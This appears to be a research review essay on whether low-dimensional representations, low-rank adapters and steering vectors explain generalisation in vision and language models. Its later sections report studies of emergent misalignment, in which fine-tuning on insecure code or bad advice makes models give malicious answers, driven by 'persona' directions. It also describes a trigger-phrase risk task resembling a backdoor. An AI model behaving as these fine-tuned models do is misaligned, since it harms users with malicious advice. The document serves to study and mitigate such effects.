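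Both studies found a similar geometry in PredNet, an artificial network trained to predict the next frame of natural videos. Ye reports that this training produced low-dimensional representations with low curvature, along with better OOD generalisation. In earlier neuroscience work, *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021) recorded from macaques to test whether early visual areas make prediction easier by straightening the path that neural activity follows from frame to frame. If that path is nearly straight, continuing in the direction of the last step predicts the next one well.

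However, PredNet does not seem to straighten videos in this way. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington et al., 2023) reports that curvature hardly changed from layer to layer in standard PredNet models, whether the clips came from the training dataset or elsewhere. This does not contradict Ye's result, which concerns how activity varies with the orientation of a grating, not how it changes over time during a video. But it weakens the general claim that learning to predict straightens representations.

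Two other PredNet models, trained with an explicit penalty on curvature, did straighten the videos considerably. Applying the orientation test to these and the standard models, and comparing models of similar dimension, would help show whether straightness improves generalisation by itself.

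## Does low dimension predict generalisation in language models?

A language model trained on a few thousand examples about one subject may change how it answers questions about quite different ones. Researchers often look to low dimension for an explanation, but they use the idea for at least three quantities:

- the dimension of the model's activity, as in the work on image models
- the parameter-space intrinsic dimension, which is the number of trainable parameters the model needs to learn a task
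- the number of directions in which fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) shifts the model's activity.

The shift caused by fine-tuning can be low-dimensional without changing the dimension of the activity itself. For example, if fine-tuning adds the same vector to every representation in a layer, it shifts the activity in only one direction. The whole cloud of points moves without changing shape, so its participation ratio and intrinsic dimension stay the same. The evidence that low dimension explains broad generalisation is much stronger for these shifts than for activity.

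### The dimension of activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token in every layer. *Less is More*, which reported a drop in dimension during grokking, also applied TwoNN to small neighbourhoods of tokens in models trained for practical tasks. One was trained to track a user's goals during a conversation. Its loss on held-out conversations was lowest after about 7,500 training batches, which would normally be a reason to stop training. But its average local dimension kept falling and its accuracy kept improving until both levelled off at around 25,000 batches.

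In a model that recognised emotions, the dimension fell from 9.9 to about 7.3 during the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 as the model overfitted. A sustained fall in dimension therefore predicted better performance, and measuring the dimension required only unlabelled training data.

In both cases the held-out data came from the same dataset as the training data, so this is evidence about in-distribution generalisation. In the same paper, fine-tuning a model on conversations lowered the dimension of held-out conversations by 1.19 standard deviations, but changed the dimension of Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles by only about 0.1. The compression was specific to the kind of text used in training, so there is little reason to expect it to help on other kinds of text.

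Dimension also predicts accuracy poorly across different models. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) studied 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. Within the LLaMA family, models with a lower dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation varied greatly between datasets, and it disappeared among models that beat the baseline accuracy. Joshi and colleagues contrast this with the strong correlation that Ansuini and colleagues found in image classifiers. A low dimension in the last layer may also partly reflect the task, since the last token has to encode little more than the letter of the chosen answer.

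### A peak in the middle layers

Results from the middle layers seem to support the opposite view. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) estimated the dimension of the last token's representation across short passages, in five models with about 7 billion parameters each. The estimated dimension was far below the 4,096 units in each layer, but it peaked clearly, between about layers 7 and 20 of 32 in most models. Untrained models had no peak, and shuffling the words greatly reduced it. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found the same peak in a newer set of models.

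Cheng and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on each layer to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether comments were toxic. Accuracy plateaued during the peak in dimension, so these were the first layers to transfer well to the new tasks. But accuracy stayed high in later layers, where the dimension was lower, so high dimension is not necessary for a linear classifier to find the information. A better interpretation is that the peak marks the layers where the model forms a representation of a passage's meaning, which later layers keep.

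Models that predicted text better also reached the peak earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error). Their peaks tended to be higher too, but the correlation between height and prediction error was weaker (−0.46) and could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Both correlations come from 15 combinations of model and text collection, which are not independent because they include only five models.

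There are two reasons for caution about the peak. If Schulte and Rügamer are right that a true rise in intrinsic dimension is impossible, the peak must reflect something else, such as variance spreading more evenly over directions. The result also depends on which points are analysed. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, used all 1,024 tokens of a single text instead of the last tokens of many passages. Shuffling the words then raised the dimension, and texts with a higher dimension were harder for the model to predict. In the study that used last tokens, higher dimension went with better prediction, even though the two studies shared three models.

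### Which of these results test a real shift?

None of the results on activity described so far shows that low dimension predicts out-of-distribution generalisation. Cheng and colleagues call their film reviews and comments "reasonably in-distribution", and they trained their classifiers on labelled examples of the new tasks.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined OOD robustness in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They tracked the effective rank of models' activity, a measure of its dimension, through pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and later stages. Training on example answers and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, two common methods, both raised the dimension. They also improved performance on familiar data but made the models less robust on OOD data. Reinforcement learning with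 automatically checked answers lowered the dimension, raised the reward and made the models' output less varied.

The harm to robustness fits the low-dimensional view. But these training methods differ in many ways besides their effect on dimension, so the comparison can't show that expansion caused the harm. Compression came with a benefit, higher reward, but reward doesn't measure OOD robustness.

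The results are mixed for a larger shift, from text to time series. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that when a pretrained language model was further trained on time series, its effective rank fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones. In a model that started from random weights, effective rank fell throughout. Averaging over all layers hides the increase in the pretrained model's middle layers.

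### How many parameters a task needs

A large model has billions of parameters, but learning a new task may require training very few. Researchers often test this with low-rank adapters, which leave a model's original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and add the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the adapter has 2,000 trainable numbers. Raising the rank by one adds another 2,000.

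Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used adapters to investigate why models learn better from some written solutions than from others. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The problems stayed the same, but the solutions came in 14 styles, ranging from a bare answer to a computer program. For each style, they trained up to 30 adapters of increasing size and found the smallest that reached a fixed training accuracy:

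$$d_{\text{int}} = \min\{\,d : \text{accuracy}(d) \ge \tau\,\}$$

Here d is the number of trainable parameters, and the threshold τ was 63 per cent for all 14 styles. Prasad and colleagues based it on the best training accuracy that any style achieved after one pass through the data.

They then tested fully trained models on GSM8K and on five OOD test sets. Three of these reworded the problems and varied their difficulty, one inserted irrelevant sentences, and one required harder arithmetic. Seven of the 14 styles show the pattern:

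| Style of solution | Parameters needed (millions) | GSM8K accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 | 14.9% | 6.2% |
| Very short, mostly equations | 533 | 44.6% | 19.2% |
| One or two sentences | 3.92 | 59.0% | 29.0% |
| One or two sentences plus eight irrelevant steps | 1,969 | 23.0% | 10.2% |
| Unrestricted reasoning from a larger Gemma model | 2.05 | 67.5% | 38.2% |
| Program that the model works through itself | 1.49 | 64.8% | 35.1% |
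| Program that a computer runs | 1.49 | 62.8% | 43.4% |

(The first figure exceeds the size of the model because a full-rank adapter has two large matrices for each original one.)

Styles that needed fewer parameters gave higher overall accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation was 0.82 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the solutions are under the model before training, and only 0.31 for solution length. For a smaller model, Gemma-3 1B, the correlations were 0.75 for the number of parameters and 0.63 for perplexity. Changing the threshold hardly affected the results. With only 14 styles, however, it is uncertain whether the number of parameters predicts accuracy better than perplexity does.

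Overall accuracy combines GSM8K with the OOD test sets. In the 4B model, ranking the 14 styles by OOD accuracy alone gives the same order, so the correlation with OOD accuracy is also 0.93. But ordinary GSM8K accuracy predicts OOD accuracy almost as well, with a correlation of 0.91 based on the published figures. The number of parameters therefore mostly predicts how well a model learns school mathematics, and adds little information about how the model handles a distribution shift. The practical advantage of this measure is that it requires only training data.

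The correlation also comes mainly from the difference between good and bad styles, and it drops to about 0.5 among the seven most accurate. The two program styles need the same number of parameters, but OOD accuracy is 8 points higher when a computer runs the program, probably because the computer makes no arithmetic mistakes.

Prasad and colleagues found better evidence for their account on a set of puzzles, where the OOD tests included harder versions and entirely new types of puzzle. On algorithmic puzzles, such as converting numbers between bases, programs needed the fewest parameters and gave the highest accuracy. The same was true of answers without reasoning on puzzles such as counting rectangles. This suggests that the measure doesn't simply favour long or careful reasoning, although the test compared only four styles of response.

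### Ease of learning is not geometry

Parameter-space intrinsic dimension measures how much of a model must change to learn a task. A small adapter can't easily store thousands of unrelated answers, so if it solves most of the training problems, it has probably learned a rule that also works on new ones. When Prasad and colleagues replaced half of the one- or two-sentence solutions with incorrect ones, the number of parameters needed rose from 3.92 million to 2.73 billion, and overall accuracy fell from 32.6 to 20.6 per cent. The incorrect solutions followed no consistent rule, so the model needed more parameters to fit them.

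None of this shows how many directions the model's activity spans. A pretrained model might already represent quantities, units and operations in a high-dimensional space and need only a small adjustment to use them for word problems. Prasad and colleagues distinguish their measure from the dimension of a data manifold.

Even for a given model, a task's parameter-space dimension also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91 per cent on GSM8K while training only 13 parameters. Training on written solutions required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Comparisons of dimension are therefore meaningful only when the training method stays the same.

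### Why a small change can spread

A rank-1 adapter adds the following vector to a layer's output:

$$b\,(a \cdot x)$$

where x is the layer's input, and a and b are the vectors that training adjusts. The added vector always points along b, and $a \cdot x$ determines its size. If $a \cdot x$ is about the same for every input, the adapter adds nearly the same vector everywhere, and this affects every behaviour that depends on the direction b. If $a \cdot x$ is close to zero except on medical questions, the change stays within medicine. Both adapters have rank 1, so low rank permits a change to spread widely but doesn't guarantee it.

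Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that adapters trained on out-of-context reasoning tasks often add nearly the same vector everywhere. In these tasks, a model has to use its fine-tuning data to answer a very different kind of question. In one, Gemma 3 12B learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and was then tested on whether it could name the real city and answer other questions about it. In another, it learned always to choose the riskier of two options, and was then tested on whether it would describe itself as a risk-taker.

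In one experiment, researchers trained a rank-64 adapter in a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In nearly all cases, these vectors lay along almost the same line, so the adapter used about one direction even though its rank allowed 64.

Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained a single steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activity, instead of an adapter. In the city task, they added it only at the city's codename. On the tasks about risk, cities and mathematical functions, the steering vectors generalised at least as well as the adapters. This is direct evidence that a one-dimensional change can produce OOD generalisation on tests far from the training data.

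Restricting the change may have helped. On the city and function tasks, adapters in all layers learned almost nothing that transferred to the test questions, while an adapter in one well-chosen layer did much better, probably because the larger set of adapters could overfit more easily. But limiting an adapter to one layer changes the number and location of the parameters as well as the number of directions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

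A one-dimensional change can also fail to generalise. In another task, the model learned to choose risky options only when a trigger phrase was present, and was then tested on whether it would report having such a trigger. With a single vector, the model was nearly perfect on new examples of the training task but answered the test questions less accurately than before fine-tuning. Adapters failed in the same way.

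Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that when the method works, the base model already represents the relevant concept, and training finds a vector that activates it. This would explain why the change can be so small, though it relies on the model already having many concepts. When they repeated the training with different random seeds, the resulting vectors had little in common, but the explanation does not require a unique direction for each concept.

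### Emergent misalignment

The same kind of generalisation can be harmful. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, though "emergent" here has no connection with causal emergence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that earlier work produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter.

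Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the directions responsible for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large set, here 2.1 million. They identified the 1,000 directions whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then added each to the original model to see its effect.

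Adding any one of the ten directions with the strongest effects to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made such answers less frequent. The strongest direction was active mainly in text by morally questionable characters, and several others were related to sarcasm. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that make such advice more likely, so the model also shows their other behaviours.

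Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four openly available models. Adding a single direction caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, while steering a misaligned model brought its rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these directions, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

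A single direction does not capture everything that fine-tuning does, though. In GPT-4o, the morally questionable persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm directions increased factual errors. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and none of their patterns matched the effect of any one direction.

### Blocking the directions during training

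These steering experiments show that a few directions are enough to produce misalignment, but not that fine-tuning needs those directions to spread it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether it does in Qwen2.5-14B, whose representations have 5,120 dimensions.

Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical answers after two different introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as cautious. The differences in the model's activity gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, and these subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while continually removing the shared directions from its activity. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5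 per cent. The result therefore depended far more on which directions the model could use than on how many, although Nadaf did not match the random directions to the shared ones by how much of the model's activity they carried.

Adding the directions to the original model at increasing strength raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4 per cent, while adding a random vector of the same size produced none.

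This is the most direct evidence that harmful behaviour spreads through a low-dimensional subspace. However, with the directions removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice in the subject it was trained on, so the intervention may have blocked the original learning and not just its spread to other subjects. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need a model that still learns to give bad advice in the training subject but no longer gives it in others.

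Removing the same directions after a model had become misaligned eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions, or removal after training may be a weaker intervention.

### Is the effect stable?

Some evidence suggests that separate training runs converge on similar directions. Nadaf compared three models trained on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. An index of how far their activity shifted in a shared direction was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found moderate to high overlap between the shifts fine-tuning caused on training questions and on unrelated test questions, as we would expect if the same directions were involved in both.

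*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of misalignment. In its experiments, the models' internal representations drifted back and forth during training whether or not the models were becoming more misaligned. The paper suggests that some of the reported misalignment may come from features of the datasets and tests, such as the length of the answers.

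Nadaf's results with computer code give some support to this concern. In the original work, presenting the insecure code as teaching material largely prevented misalignment, which suggested that the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the code. But Nadaf's models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on the insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the teaching version. The steering experiments are persuasive evidence that a few directions can control broad behaviour, but it is still unclear why a particular dataset activates them.
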